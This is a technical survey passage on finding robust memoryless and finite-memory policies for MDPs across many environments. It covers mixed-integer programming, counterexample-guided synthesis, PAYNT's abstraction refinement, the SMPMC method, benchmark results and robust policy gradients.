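An MDP has only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, so a program can search all of them. A complete search either finds a robust policy or proves that none of them is robust. It doesn't need rectangularity, and it can handle thresholds below 1, where no exact method seems to be known for policies with unlimited memory.

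People who carry out a policy often want a simple one. Steimle's doctoral thesis describes doctors deciding when to prescribe drugs against heart attacks and strokes. Two well-established calculators give conflicting estimates of a patient's risk, and the best treatment plan depends on which one the doctor believes. In *Multi-model Markov decision processes*, Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2021) therefore let an MDP have several models of its rewards and transitions, and look for the single policy with the best weighted average performance over the models. This multi-model MDP is a multi-environment MDP with a prior. They focus mainly on policies that depend only on the patient's current state and the time, because these are easy to put into practice.

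On small random problems, Steimle found that policies that also use the history did only slightly better, if at all. History can help more on other problems. In the two-action example, a single trial round raised the best deterministic guarantee from 0.3 to 0.68.

A finite class of policies can also include memory. If a policy may use k memory values, the memory can be made part of the state, which multiplies the number of states by k. A memoryless policy on the larger model then chooses both an action and the next memory value. The class grows quickly with memory. *An Oracle-Guided Approach to Constrained Policy Synthesis Under Uncertainty* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) shows this with Herman's protocol, in which a ring of computers flips coins to settle which one holds a token. If the coin's bias can be 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, there are nine policies without memory. With one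 bit of memory per computer there are 648, and if each computer's choices may also depend on the bits it reads, there are 10,368. If a complete search finds no suitable policy with one bit of memory, there may still be one with two bits.

### One large program

For a single known environment, a linear program finds the best policy. For several environments, the program needs variables that force the same policy on all of them. Let x(s, a) be 1 if the policy plays a in state s and 0 otherwise, and let v_e(s) be the value of state s in environment e. The program looks for numbers that satisfy

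Σ x(s, a) = 1 for every state s, where the sum runs over the actions,

v_e(s) ≤ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P_e(s, a, s′) · v_e(s′) + M · (1 − x(s, a)) for every e, s and a,

v_e(s₀) ≥ ν for every environment e, where s₀ is the initial state.

This is a mixed-integer linear program because some variables must be whole numbers. If the policy plays a in s, the term with the large constant M is zero, so v_e(s) can be at most the value of playing a. Otherwise, the term is so large that the inequality has no effect. With rewards between 0 and 1, M = 1/(1 − γ) is large enough.

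Applying the inequalities for the chosen actions repeatedly shows that v_e(s₀) can't exceed the policy's true value in e. The true values also satisfy all the inequalities, so the program has a solution exactly when some deterministic policy has value at least ν in every environment. This argument can fail without discounting, because a state that returns to itself forever satisfies v ≤ v for any v. A solution could then give that state the value 1 although the process never reaches the target. A program for success probabilities must exclude such loops or fix the number of steps.

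The program turns "for all environments" into a conjunction, with one block of inequalities per environment and the variables x shared by all blocks. For N states, A actions and E environments, it has NA binary variables, NE real variables and N + NAE + E constraints. A problem with 100 states, 10 actions and 20 environments has 1,000 binary variables and about 20,000 constraints, which is not large for a modern solver. But thirty on/off switches would produce more than a billion environments, each with its own block.

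A rectangular set doesn't need a block per environment, because a single vector v can hold the worst-case value of every state. Huynh and colleagues' program for interval MDPs has one binary variable per state-action pair and one value per state. The local sets can have exponentially many corners, so instead of writing one inequality per corner, they use the same duality trick as in robust policy evaluation. The program's size then grows only linearly with the number of next states.

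When the environments are given as a list, the constant M causes difficulties even in small programs. Solvers use branch and bound, which first relaxes the program to a linear program by letting each x(s, a) take any value between 0 and 1. The linear program's optimum is at least as high as that of the original program. If this bound doesn't settle the question, the solver considers two separate cases, one with a chosen variable set to 0 and the other with it set to 1.

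In the two-action example, suppose the program maximizes the worst-case value. With M = 1 and x(a) = p, the relaxed constraints allow values of up to 0.3 + p in e1 and 1.2 − p in e2. The relaxed optimum is 0.75, at p = 0.45, while the best deterministic policy has a robust value of 0.3. Lowering M to 0.6, the smallest constant that works here, gives 0.55, the robust value of the best randomized policy. In longer problems M has to cover all possible future rewards, and the relaxation can exploit the resulting slack at every step. The bound can then be higher than any value a policy could reach, and the solver has to branch on almost every decision.

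In *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on 480 versions of a machine-maintenance problem, with the weighted average as the objective. The problems had four or eight states, four or eight actions, four or eight steps and up to 20 models. Even the smallest has 4^16 policies, or about four billion. A commercial solver, given five minutes per problem, finished only 50. In those 50, the solver started from the best policy for the averaged model, which was already close enough to the upper bound for it to stop.

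They also tried splitting the program in two. A master program picks a policy, a simple calculation finds its value in each model, and the result goes back to the master program as a new constraint. This solved no more problems than before. Each constraint is exact for the chosen policy but loosens by up to M for every visit to a state where another policy acts differently, so it excludes little besides the chosen policy.

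Their third method does not use M. It starts by letting each model have its own policy, which makes each an ordinary MDP, and then fixes a shared action for all models in one state after another. The models' best values under the actions fixed so far give an upper bound for all policies that agree with these actions. If the bound is too low, the method skips those policies. It solved 409 of the 480 problems, including all 120 of the smallest size in under two seconds each.

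With small changes, the method also works for the worst case. In the two-action example at ν = 0.5, separate policies reach 0.9 in e1 and 0.8 in e2, so the search has to continue. If the policy must play a in both environments, the value in e2 drops to 0.2, and if it must play b in both, the value in e1 drops to 0.3, so no deterministic policy is robust. The search starts with the ∀∃ question, which is easy, and approaches the ∃∀ question one decision at a time. Its worst-case running time grows linearly with the number of models but exponentially with the number of states times the number of steps. With eight states, 20 models and large differences between them, most runs hit the time limit.

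### Learning from counterexamples

Many of the environments in a long list may not matter, because a policy that copes with a few difficult ones copes with the rest. Counterexample-guided synthesis tries to find those few. It keeps a short list of environments, which is empty at first, and repeats two steps:

1. Guess a policy that reaches the threshold in every environment on the short list. If there is none, no robust policy exists, and the search ends.
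2. Check the policy against the full set. If it reaches the threshold everywhere, it is robust, and the search ends. Otherwise, add an environment in which it fails to the short list.

In the two-action example with ν = 0.5 and deterministic policies, the short list starts empty, so the first guess can be any policy, say a. The check shows that a has value 0.2 in e2, so e2 goes on the list. The next guess must reach 0.5 in e2, which leaves only b. The check shows that b has value 0.3 in e1, so e1 goes on the list too. Since a fails in e2 and b fails in e1, no guesses remain and no deterministic policy is robust. At ν = 0.3, the second guess, b, would have passed the check.

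Each failed check finds an environment that is not yet on the list, because the guessed policy succeeds in every environment already there. The number of failed checks is therefore at most the number of environments, however many policies there are. This bound depends on an exact guessing step, which must find a policy that succeeds in every listed environment or prove that none exists. Adding the new environment to the list excludes every policy that fails in it, whereas a search that excluded only the guessed policy could have to try every policy in turn.

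The guessing step is a robust problem for a shorter list of environments, so it is NP-complete, and its mixed-integer program grows by one block per round. The check solves one system of linear equations per environment when the environments are listed, but becomes an NP-complete search too when they are described by a symbolic set.

If ten environments out of a billion are enough to decide the question, the loop needs only ten blocks. But it can answer no only after it has collected a set of environments that no single policy can win, and sometimes that set is the entire list. For example, any three of the clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y" can be satisfied together, but all four cannot, so the loop needs all four environments. The product-partition problem has only two environments and at most two failed checks, and the difficulty is entirely in the guess.

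According to Heck and colleagues, the main advantage of guessing and checking is that a logic solver can handle the combinations of choices while a probabilistic model checker computes the values. A single large program has to solve the MDP by linear programming, which is typically much slower than value iteration or policy iteration.

A failed check can exclude even more candidates if we know why the policy failed. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the example of a controller that switches a device between power modes while requests wait in a queue, and that must not lose too many requests. The design space contains over 43 million candidates. Suppose the first candidate has a queue with room for one request and loses too many. The analysis shows that even the most power-hungry mode would lose too many with this queue, so all candidates with this queue size can be excluded, whatever their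 other settings.

To find the decisions that make a policy fail, a program looks for a part of the policy's Markov chain that violates the requirement on its own. Every policy that makes the same decisions in this part also fails. The fewer decisions the part involves, the more policies it rules out. Finding the smallest such part is NP-hard, so programs use fast methods that look for a reasonably small one.

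*Inductive Synthesis for Probabilistic Programs Reaches New Horizons* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2021) improves this step with bounds. In its example, the probability of reaching a bad state must be at most 0.3. A first decision leads either to state s1, where this probability is at least 0.6, or to s2, where it is at least 0.2. A second decision determines whether the probability rises by a further 0.2. The four candidates therefore reach the bad state with probabilities 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and only the last is acceptable.

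If the search begins with the worst candidate, the usual analysis attributes the failure to both decisions, because the path through s1 involves both, and it rules out only one candidate. The improved method first uses a single calculation covering all candidates to find a lower bound, for each state, on the probability of reaching the bad state. For s1 this bound is 0.6, which is already too high, so the first decision alone is enough to cause the failure, and one test rules out two candidates.

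### Bounding many policies at once

That calculation is the core of abstraction refinement, which evaluates whole sets of policies instead of single ones. The method works on a colored MDP, the compact model in which each action is labeled with the parameter values that enable it. Choosing values for only some of the parameters leaves an ordinary MDP. Andriushchenko and colleagues call this labeling the coloring, and it may fix only some of the parameters for each action.

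*Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (2026) uses a simpler version, in which the states themselves have colors and a policy must take the same action in all states of one color. Heck and colleagues use a more general version, which assigns each action the set of complete choices that enable it. A logical formula can then restrict the allowed choices, as in the beetle example.

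A policy that may ignore the coloring and choose freely in each state can be inconsistent, meaning that it uses different values of the same parameter in different states. Finding the best and the worst of these unrestricted policies takes two ordinary MDP computations. Since the unrestricted policies include all the consistent ones, their best and worst values are upper and lower bounds for every consistent policy in the set.

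For a set of policies and a threshold ν, there are four cases:

- The upper bound is below ν. All policies in the set fail, and the search discards it.
- The lower bound is at least ν. All policies in the set succeed, and the search can return any of them.
- The upper bound is at least ν and the policy that attains it is consistent. This policy is a solution.
- Otherwise the bounds are inconclusive. The search splits the set in two and examines each half.

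Suppose a coin flip sends the process to one of two states. In the first, action a succeeds with probability 0.9 and b with 0.3. In the second, a succeeds with probability 0.2 and b with 0.8. One parameter determines the action for both states. If a policy may ignore this constraint and choose different actions in the two states, the best one plays a in the first and b in the second and succeeds with probability 0.85. The worst one does the opposite and succeeds with probability 0.25. No policy can therefore reach a threshold of 0.9, and every policy meets a threshold of 0.2. At 0.5 the bounds are inconclusive, because reaching 0.85 requires different actions in the two states. Splitting the set leaves one policy in each half. Both have value 0.55, so the search succeeds at 0.5 but would discard both halves at 0.6.

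The search always ends, because a set with a single policy gives a Markov chain, whose bounds coincide. How soon it ends depends on how it splits the sets. PAYNT, the tool in which Andriushchenko and colleagues implemented the method, considers splitting only parameters that the best unrestricted policy used inconsistently. For each one, it estimates how much the conflicting values differ in each state where they matter, multiplies that difference by the expected number of visits to the state, and adds up the results. It then splits the parameter with the highest total so that the conflicting values fall in different halves.

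The MDP for a large set of policies contains every state that any of them can reach, so it can be much larger than the Markov chain of one policy. When it is, testing single policies and learning from their failures takes less computation. PAYNT can also alternate between the two methods, depending on which is making better progress. For a version of Herman's protocol with 3.1 million candidates, alternating reduced the search from a day to minutes. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (2022) applies the same bounds to controllers with memory. To find the best controller, it raises the threshold to the value of each solution it finds until no candidates remain.

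### The inner loop over environments

With several environments, the bounds become less informative. For large families of environments, *Policies Grow on Trees* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2024) uses a single MDP in which each choice selects both an action and the environment that determines its outcome. If the best value of this MDP is below ν, every policy fails in every environment. But a high value is only weak evidence that a robust policy exists, because the maximization also picks the most favourable environment. In the two-action example, the best value is 0.9, although the best robust value of a deterministic policy is 0.3.

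They therefore let an opponent pick the environment anew in each state, in a game similar to the one PAGE solves. Again, winning the game yields a robust policy, but losing it is inconclusive. After a loss they split the set of environments and get several policies for different parts of the set, whereas a search for one policy has to split the set of policies.

Heck and colleagues extended PAYNT in this way, with an outer loop over sets of policies and an inner loop over environments. They tried two versions of the inner loop.

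The one-by-one version first computes the best policy in the current set for one environment. It leaves open the decisions in states that the process never reaches there. It then moves to the next environment, keeps the decisions already made and chooses the best actions for the open ones. If the resulting policy succeeds in every environment, it is robust. If it fails in one, the program compares it with the best policy for that environment, and the outer loop splits the set at a decision on which the two differ. If even the best policy in the set fails in some environment, the program can discard the whole set.

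The environments built from clauses show why it helps to leave decisions open. For "x or y", the program picks the literal x and sets x to true. It never visits the state for y, so y stays open. For "not x or y", x is already true, so the program must set y to true. These values also satisfy "x or not y", so a single pass finds a policy for three environments. If the list also contains "not x or not y", the policy fails on it. The best policy for that environment sets x or y to false, so the outer loop splits on that variable.

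The nested version fixes a complete policy and then uses abstraction refinement a second time, to look for an environment in which the policy fails. Only the environment's choices remain, and the program computes the lowest value they can produce when they are allowed to be inconsistent. If this value is at least ν, the policy is robust, and one MDP computation has covered all environments. If it is below ν and the choices that produce it are consistent, they form a counterexample. If they are inconsistent, the program splits the set of environments.

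The earlier three-branch example, with success probability (x² + (1 − x) + 1/4)/3, shows the effect. Let x be a switch that is either 0 or 1, and let ν be 1/3. If the environment may use different values of x in different steps, the lowest success probability is 1/12, which is inconclusive. After splitting on x, both x = 0 and x = 1 give 5/12, so the policy passes. The bound of 1/12 is the (s,a)-rectangular one, and splitting gradually removes its pessimism.

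The nested version can handle very many environments at once, but it has to fix every decision before it begins. A policy that suits one environment may then fail in another because of decisions that the one-by-one version would have left open. On 82 test problems, with a half-hour limit each, the one-by-one version solved 43, including nine that the nested version didn't. The nested version solved 40, including six that the one-by-one version didn't. On a power-management problem with no solution, the nested version took 3 seconds and the one-by-one version took 228. On a problem in which a robot collects rocks from unknown positions, the one-by-one version took 1.4 seconds and the nested version took 21.

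The number of parameter combinations is a poor guide to a problem's difficulty. Both versions took less than eight seconds to find a robust policy for a drone problem with 7,903 states and about 10^1552 combinations, but neither could solve an obstacle problem with 92 states and about 10^15 combinations. In the drone problem, a few bounds were presumably enough to settle very large sets of policies.

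All these computations also have limited precision, 10^−4 in the tests by Heck and colleagues. This is enough for most practical thresholds but not for the product-partition problem, where margins can be far smaller. A complete search can settle such cases only with exact arithmetic.

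## Putting a model checker inside a logic solver

When abstraction refinement discards a set of policies, it excludes only that set, even though the decisions that made it fail may occur in many other sets. A logic solver can exclude all policies with that combination of decisions at once. Heck and colleagues combine this technique with a model checker's bounds in a method called satisfiability modulo probabilistic model checking (SMPMC). It finds robust policies under any constraints that a logical formula over finitely many parameters can express.

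### The problem as one formula

SMPMC starts from a colored MDP with integer parameters, where x contains the controllable parameters for the policy and y the uncontrollable parameters for the environment. A formula τ(x, y) specifies which assignments are allowed. In the beetle example, x consists of the directions d_r, d_g, d_b and d_y for red, green, blue and yellow tiles, and y consists of the coordinates s_x and s_y of the starting cell. Here τ requires d_b and d_y to differ and the starting cell to be (0, 0), (2, 0) or (0, 2).

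Let viable(x, y) be true exactly if the chain for x and y has a value of at least ν. The robust problem asks whether this sentence is true:

∃x ∀y : τ(x, y) → viable(x, y).

The arrow means "implies", so a policy does not have to succeed in environments that τ excludes. But a policy that moves north on both blue and yellow tiles violates τ for every starting cell, so the implication holds for every y and the policy satisfies the sentence without being evaluated. Heck and colleagues therefore consider only policies that τ allows in at least one environment, and show how to add this condition to the sentence.

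"Viable" is not built into logic solvers. One option is to write the equations for the value of each Markov chain into the formula, which makes it very large. Another is to list the truth value of "viable" for every assignment. This list would have 576 entries for the beetle example, but more than 10^100 for many of the benchmarks. SMPMC instead calls a model checker during the search, whenever the solver needs information about "viable".

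### How a solver learns from conflicts

Modern solvers search for satisfying values by conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). Suppose a formula has many variables and contains the clauses "not a or b", "not a or not b or c" and "not b or not c". The solver guesses values one at a time and works out what each guess forces. It might first guess that an unrelated variable d is true, and then that a is true. The first clause now forces b to be true and the second forces c to be true, which contradicts the third. The solver traces the contradiction back to a alone and adds the clause "not a" to the formula. A simpler search would only have ruled out d and a both being true, so it would have tried a again after changing d.

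Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends this method to formulas about numbers and other objects. The main solver treats a statement such as "u + v < 3" as a variable that is true or false. A specialized theory solver checks whether the truth values assigned so far can all hold together. If they can't, it returns a conflicting set of them, and the main solver learns a clause from that set. Bjørner and Nachmanson describe in *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers* how the SMT solver Z3 arranges several theory solvers around a central one in this way.

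Users can also add their own theory solvers. *Satisfiability Modulo Custom Theories in Z3* (Bjørner, Eisenhofer and Kovács, 2023) introduced an interface through which Z3 calls a user's program during the search, so users don't have to write out all the facts of the theory beforehand. Heck and colleagues used this interface to connect Z3 to the model checker Storm.

### Refuting an incomplete policy

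Z3 calls the theory solver whenever it fixes a value, so most checks concern partial assignments. Each check uses the same bound as abstraction refinement. The theory solver keeps every action of the colored MDP that some completion of the partial assignment enables, and Storm computes the highest value of the resulting MDP. No completion can exceed this value, so if it is below the threshold ν, the partial assignment is a conflict.

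Suppose the beetle starts in the south-west corner, the target gives a reward of 1, and ν is 1. In a run that Heck and colleagues sketch, the solver has chosen north on yellow tiles, south on red tiles and west on blue tiles, but has not yet chosen a direction for green tiles. The corner is yellow and the tile north of it is blue, so the beetle goes one step north and then pushes against the western edge of the grid forever. Its highest possible value is 0, which is below ν, so the solver need not try any direction for green tiles.

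The check misses some conflicts, because it takes only one MDP computation, while deciding whether a partial assignment has a successful completion is NP-hard. In the earlier example, where one parameter sets the action after either result of a coin flip, the first check finds no conflict at ν = 0.6, so the solver has to try both values. The check is exact once all parameters are fixed, so the search always ends with a correct answer, up to the precision of the model checker.

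Two implementation details save time. SMPMC reports no conflicts until Z3 reaches its first complete assignment, since a lucky guess sometimes solves the problem at once. It also stores the results of earlier model checks, because model checking takes most of its running time.

### Dropping irrelevant parameters

The fewer values a conflict contains, the more assignments it excludes. In the beetle's run, the conflict contains the values for yellow, red and blue. But the beetle visits only a yellow tile and a blue tile, so its direction on red tiles is irrelevant. SMPMC drops the red value and learns that "north on yellow and west on blue" fails. This excludes 16 of the 192 policies, whereas the original conflict would have excluded only four.

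In general, SMPMC finds the states that the process can still reach and keeps only the parameters that affect the available actions there. Heck and colleagues prove that this smaller set is still a conflict. The other parameters cannot change anything in the reachable part of the MDP, so the MDP's highest value stays the same. Finding the relevant parameters takes only a search through the reachable states, whereas the counterexample generalization that earlier tools use is NP-hard.

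SMPMC does not need that step because it checks policies before they are complete. In the earlier four-candidate example from Andriushchenko and colleagues, the probability of reaching a bad state must not exceed 0.3. A bad first decision alone makes this probability at least 0.6, and a bad second decision alone makes it at least 0.4. If Z3 fixes either bad decision first, the check can therefore reject it before the other decision is fixed, which excludes two of the four candidates.

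The conflicts that SMPMC finds are not always the smallest possible. Suppose a process enters a state governed by parameter p with probability 0.01, and otherwise a state governed by parameter q, where a bad value of q means certain failure. If Z3 fixes p first and then gives q the bad value, the conflict contains both values because both states are reachable, even though the value of q alone would be enough. The solver may then have to refute the same value of q again for other values of p. A method that also considered how often the process visits each state could avoid this. Heck and colleagues mention using more information from the model checker as a possible improvement.

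Even so, the conflicts can exclude many assignments. On one benchmark with 54 states, about 3 · 10^14 assignments and no solution, SMPMC finished after 575,661 iterations, or about one iteration for every 560 million assignments. This took 12 minutes, while PAYNT's abstraction refinement took 19 seconds.

### The "for all" part

So far the solver has only looked for parameter values that satisfy a formula. Z3 handles the universal quantifier with model-based quantifier instantiation. This follows the guess-and-check loop of counterexample-guided synthesis, but both steps run inside one solver and use the same theory check. A counterexample is an assignment to y that satisfies τ but makes viable false.

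The search for a counterexample reverses the check by fixing the policy and having Storm compute the lowest value that the open environment parameters allow. One computation can therefore rule out many environments as counterexamples at once, as in the nested version of PAYNT.

Heck and colleagues work through this for the beetle with three possible starting cells. The first candidate goes west on red tiles, north on yellow tiles and east on green and blue tiles. From the south-west corner, the beetle goes north, then east onto the fountain, and eventually reaches the target. But from the south-east corner, (2, 0), it never gets there, so this starting cell is a counterexample that rules out the candidate. The next candidate goes east on red and blue tiles and north on green and yellow tiles. Z3 finds no starting cell from which this policy fails, so it is robust.

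In this trace, the new conflict contains the complete policy and the starting cell (2, 0). Heck and colleagues note that it excludes at least this policy and may exclude more. It can exclude more because every robust policy must work from (2, 0), so Z3 can add the condition viable(d_r, d_g, d_b, d_y, 2, 0) with all four directions open. Every later partial policy must then also pass a check for this starting cell. This check is much stronger than one that also leaves the starting cell open, because the maximization can no longer use the most favourable environment. SMPMC tracks these new versions of viable as Z3 creates them.

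In the worst case, the solver may have to collect a very large number of environments, as one would expect for a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem.

### Decision trees as constraints

Because τ can be any logical formula, it can also require a policy to be simple, for example a small decision tree. A decision tree represents a policy as a series of questions about the state, such as "is the x-coordinate at least 6?". Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which gives the action. A tree with five nodes is much easier for a person to read and check than a table with thousands of states.

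Some earlier tools convert a finished policy into a tree, which may be large even if another, equally good policy has a small one. Others limit only the tree's depth. SMPMC searches for the policy and the tree together. For a tree with n nodes, τ contains variables that determine whether each node is a leaf, which feature it tests, the number it compares the feature with, and its children. A leaf stores an action instead of a number. Further conditions require (n + 1)/2 leaves, exactly one parent for every node except the root, and a policy that takes the tree's action in every state.

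If the solver finds no solution, no tree of that size is robust. Trying n = 1, 3, 5 and so on therefore yields the smallest robust tree. Heck and colleagues describe SMPMC as the first complete method that can do this.

### The experiments

Heck and colleagues tested SMPMC on 372 benchmarks, about half of which have a solution. Each run had one processor core, 30 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. The benchmarks fall into four classes:

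- Robust decision trees: find a tree with a given number of nodes that works in every environment.
- Constrained policies: find a decision tree for one POMDP, or a Markov chain in a given set that also keeps within a cost limit.
- Robust policies: find a policy, memoryless or with fixed memory, that works in every environment, with no further constraints. This class also includes Markov chains that have to withstand changes in their parameters.
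- Plain policies: find a policy for one POMDP, or a suitable Markov chain in a given set.

The comparison programs were PAYNT and a "monolithic" baseline, which gives Z3 the whole problem as a single formula in linear arithmetic, without a model checker. PAYNT does not support every class. Heck and colleagues added the one-by-one inner loop over environments so that PAYNT could handle robust policies. The table shows how many benchmarks each program solved and, in parentheses, how many only that program solved.

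| Class | Benchmarks | SMPMC | PAYNT, abstraction refinement | PAYNT, counterexamples | Monolithic solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust decision trees | 112 | 77 (53) | not supported | not supported | 24 (0) |
| Constrained policies | 72 | 54 (1) | not supported | 54 (1) | 31 (0) |
| Robust policies | 82 | 43 (16) | 43 (16) | not supported | 7 (0) |
| Plain policies | 106 | 88 (5) | 86 (8) | 24 (0) | 30 (0) |
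| Total | 372 | 262 (75) | 129 (24) | 78 (1) | 92 (0) |

PAYNT's third strategy, which alternates between the other two, solved 23 of the plain problems. PAYNT's counterexample method does not support 57 of the plain problems, which partly explains why it solved few of them.

SMPMC's overall lead comes almost entirely from the first class, where its only competitor is a baseline that Heck and colleagues wrote because no existing tool handled such problems. In the other three classes together, SMPMC solved 185 of 260 benchmarks, and the best PAYNT strategy for each class solved 183. On the plain problems, PAYNT's strategies together solved 93 benchmarks, five more than SMPMC, although trying each strategy in turn takes longer. SMPMC's main advantage is therefore that one program covers all four classes at about the speed of specialized ones.

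The 112 decision-tree problems pair each of 14 models with eight tree sizes from 1 to 15 nodes. SMPMC found a tree in 40 cases and proved in 37 that none exists. These results determine the size of the smallest robust tree for nine of the models. The largest of these trees has 15 nodes and is for a small obstacle problem with two memory values. SMPMC ruled out a 13-node tree for that problem in 11 seconds and found the 15-node tree in less than five. The monolithic solver finished only problems that SMPMC also solved, and took about 20 times as long on average.

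Of the 35 unsolved cases, 13 have a known answer because a smaller tree already solves the same model. Replacing a leaf with a question that leads to the same action on both branches adds two nodes and keeps a robust tree robust. A model with a five-node solution therefore also has solutions with 7, 9 and 15 nodes. SMPMC treats each size as a new problem and ran out of time on these 13 cases.

### Where the two methods differ

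For robust policies, SMPMC and PAYNT each solved 43 of the 82 benchmarks. Only 27 of these were the same, so together they solved 59. SMPMC was generally faster on the 27 that both solved.

One problem that only SMPMC solved has two agents pushing boxes, with 20,880 states and about 10^18 assignments. SMPMC found a robust solution in 55 seconds, and at a higher threshold it proved in about six minutes that none exists. In contrast, PAYNT solved the drone problem from the previous section in seconds, while SMPMC did not finish. PAYNT also solved an obstacle problem with only 83 states in 0.4 seconds. SMPMC did not solve it within the half hour, although it needed only 0.6 seconds to show that a variant with a different threshold has no solution.

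A plausible explanation is that PAYNT can accept a consistent policy that the model checker happens to find. SMPMC uses the model checker only to refute, so it must fix every relevant parameter itself before accepting a policy. PAYNT suits problems with thousands of parameters and many good policies, while SMPMC does better when a few decisions, or the constraints in τ, rule out most policies.

The number of states matters less for both programs. SMPMC solved one plain problem with 1.65 million states in 46 seconds and two iterations, but it failed on a drone problem with 1,226 states and about 10^114 assignments.

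### Collecting rocks with a five-node tree

In the benchmark Rocks-6-4, a robot has to collect four rocks on a six-by-six grid. The environment determines where the rocks are, and the robot needs one policy for all possible rock positions. Whenever it moves, it slips to the left of its direction of movement with probability 0.1.

The model comes from *Policies Grow on Trees*, where Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that a single policy wins in every environment but that their algorithm did not find it. The opponent in that algorithm's game can in effect move a rock away from the robot's route, just as it could move the chair in their example of a robot crossing a room. The robot then loses, although it can win when the rocks stay in place.

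SMPMC showed in 1.2 seconds that no one-node tree is robust, and in 16 seconds that no three-node tree is. After about four minutes it found a robust tree with five nodes:

- In the rightmost column (x ≥ 6), move up.
- In any other column, move left, unless the robot is in the bottom row.
- In the bottom row of the other columns, move down.

The last rule moves the robot even though it is already at the edge, because when it tries to move down, a slip to its own left takes it one cell to the right on the grid. The tree never chooses to move right, so the robot crosses the bottom row by slipping, with about ten attempts per cell. In the rightmost column it climbs until a slip pushes it into the next column, then moves left, occasionally slipping down, until it is back at the bottom. By repeating this path, the robot eventually visits every cell with probability 1, so it collects the rocks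 wherever they are.

The restriction to small trees may have made the problem easier. Without a tree, the benchmark for the same model has almost 10^329 assignments, and SMPMC, PAYNT and the monolithic solver all failed to find a solution within 30 minutes. If a five-node tree can test only the two coordinates and choose among four directions, there are fewer than 20,000 possible trees. SMPMC also found trees with 7, 9 and 13 nodes, but the searches for 11 and 15 nodes ran out of time.

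The policy also depends on exactly how the robot slips in the model. A robot that never slipped would stay in the bottom row forever, and one that slipped to the right would not follow this spiral either. The tree is robust against every placement of the rocks because the problem includes those environments, but the problem includes no uncertainty about the slipping.

### Limits and later work

All parameters of SMPMC take finitely many values. A designer can let a coin's bias be 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, but SMPMC cannot cover every bias in between, so a policy that passes at these nine values might fail between them. The probabilities in a randomized policy are also limited to finitely many values. Memory must have a fixed size, as in the other complete searches. All the programs failed on several obstacle problems with two or three memory values, although none of these problems has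 more than 1,707 states. SMPMC left 110 of the 372 benchmarks unsolved.

The model checker's limited precision matters more in SMPMC than in a program that only evaluates finished policies. If a value is very close to the threshold, an error could make a good partial policy count as a conflict, and the solver would then exclude all its completions.

Solvers such as Z3 can also handle real-valued parameters directly. *Policy Synthesis for Interval MDPs via Polyhedral Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses Z3 for interval MDPs, with one step to propose a solution and another to verify it. According to the paper, Z3 has no worst-case guarantee on running time for formulas with quantifiers. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of policies in the proposing step and with the number of corners of the uncertainty set in the verifying step.

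In principle, SMPMC could also handle interval probabilities. Its refutation step needs only an upper bound on the value that any completion of a partial policy can achieve. If nature can choose the probabilities separately in each state, robust value iteration would provide such a bound by computing the best value against the worst-case probabilities. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), Storm already supports interval MDPs and makes it easy to build simple algorithms on its data structures.

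*Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (2026) extends abstraction refinement for colored MDPs to conditional probabilities, such as the chance of reaching a target given that another event occurs. *dtControl2+$\varepsilon$* (2026) looks for decision trees for MDPs and gives up some optimality to make the trees easier to explain.

Zvizdenco, Veiga Bosquetti and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains*, study which sensors a robot needs to reach its goal within a given expected number of steps. They credit SMPMC with large speedups but call their problem fundamentally different. The problem is to decide whether some choice of sensors and policy suffices, so it has no "for all" part. If policies were deterministic and memoryless, both choices could be expressed as controllable parameters, but they also allow randomized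 policies, whose probabilities are real numbers. Their best method splits the POMDP into smaller parts and handles instances about a thousand times larger than the original approach did.

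## Settling for local optima and statistical guarantees

A complete search has to account for every policy. It works only with finitely many policies and environments, and even then it often runs out of time. Gradient methods look for a good policy without proving that no better one exists. They improve a randomized policy step by step and can handle lists of over a hundred thousand environments. When the environments form a continuum, one can draw a random sample of them and accept a guarantee that covers most environments instead of all.

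### Improving a policy in its worst environment

A memoryless randomized policy is a table of probabilities π(s, a). In any one environment, its value changes smoothly with these numbers, and the slope with respect to π(s, a) is

(expected discounted number of visits to s) · Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward for playing a in s now and following the policy afterwards. Gradient ascent repeatedly computes these slopes and shifts some probability towards the actions with the higher ones.

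With several environments, the goal is to maximize the robust value. The usual method finds the worst environment for the current policy, takes one gradient step in that environment, and repeats. It needs only a way to find the worst environment, not rectangularity.

In the two-action example, a policy that plays a with probability p has value 0.3 + 0.6p in e1 and 0.8 − 0.6p in e2. Suppose p starts at 0.2 and each step adds 0.3 times the slope of the value in the worst environment. At first that environment is e1, with slope 0.6, so p rises to 0.38 and then to 0.56. The second step lowers the robust value from 0.528 to 0.464. The worst environment is now e2, with slope −0.6, so p falls back to 0.38. From then on p alternates between 0.38 and 0.56 and never reaches the optimum, 5/12.

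This is because the robust value has a kink at 5/12, where the worst environment changes. The slope jumps from 0.6 to −0.6 and is never zero. At the kink, both slopes and all their weighted averages are subgradients. Steps that shrink over time let p settle there, and a program can keep the best policy it has seen in case a later step lowers the robust value.

### A hundred thousand environments

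*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to lists of POMDPs. Each policy has a fixed number of memory values, and for each memory value and observation it has one set of probabilities for the next action and another for the next memory value. Gradient ascent therefore learns what to remember as well as how to act. A heuristic chooses the number of memory values by first solving a few of the environments.

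In a small example, an agent has to cross a grid with an obstacle in one of three positions. The agent can see whether its current row contains an obstacle but not where it is on the grid, and each collision carries a penalty of 100. A policy optimized for one obstacle position hits the obstacle at least once on average for at least one of the other positions. The robust method finds a policy with two memory values that hits the obstacle with a probability of at most about 2% for all three positions.

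The RFPG algorithm finds the worst environment for the current policy, takes ten gradient steps in that environment, and repeats until time runs out. It then returns the policy with the best robust value among those it evaluated.

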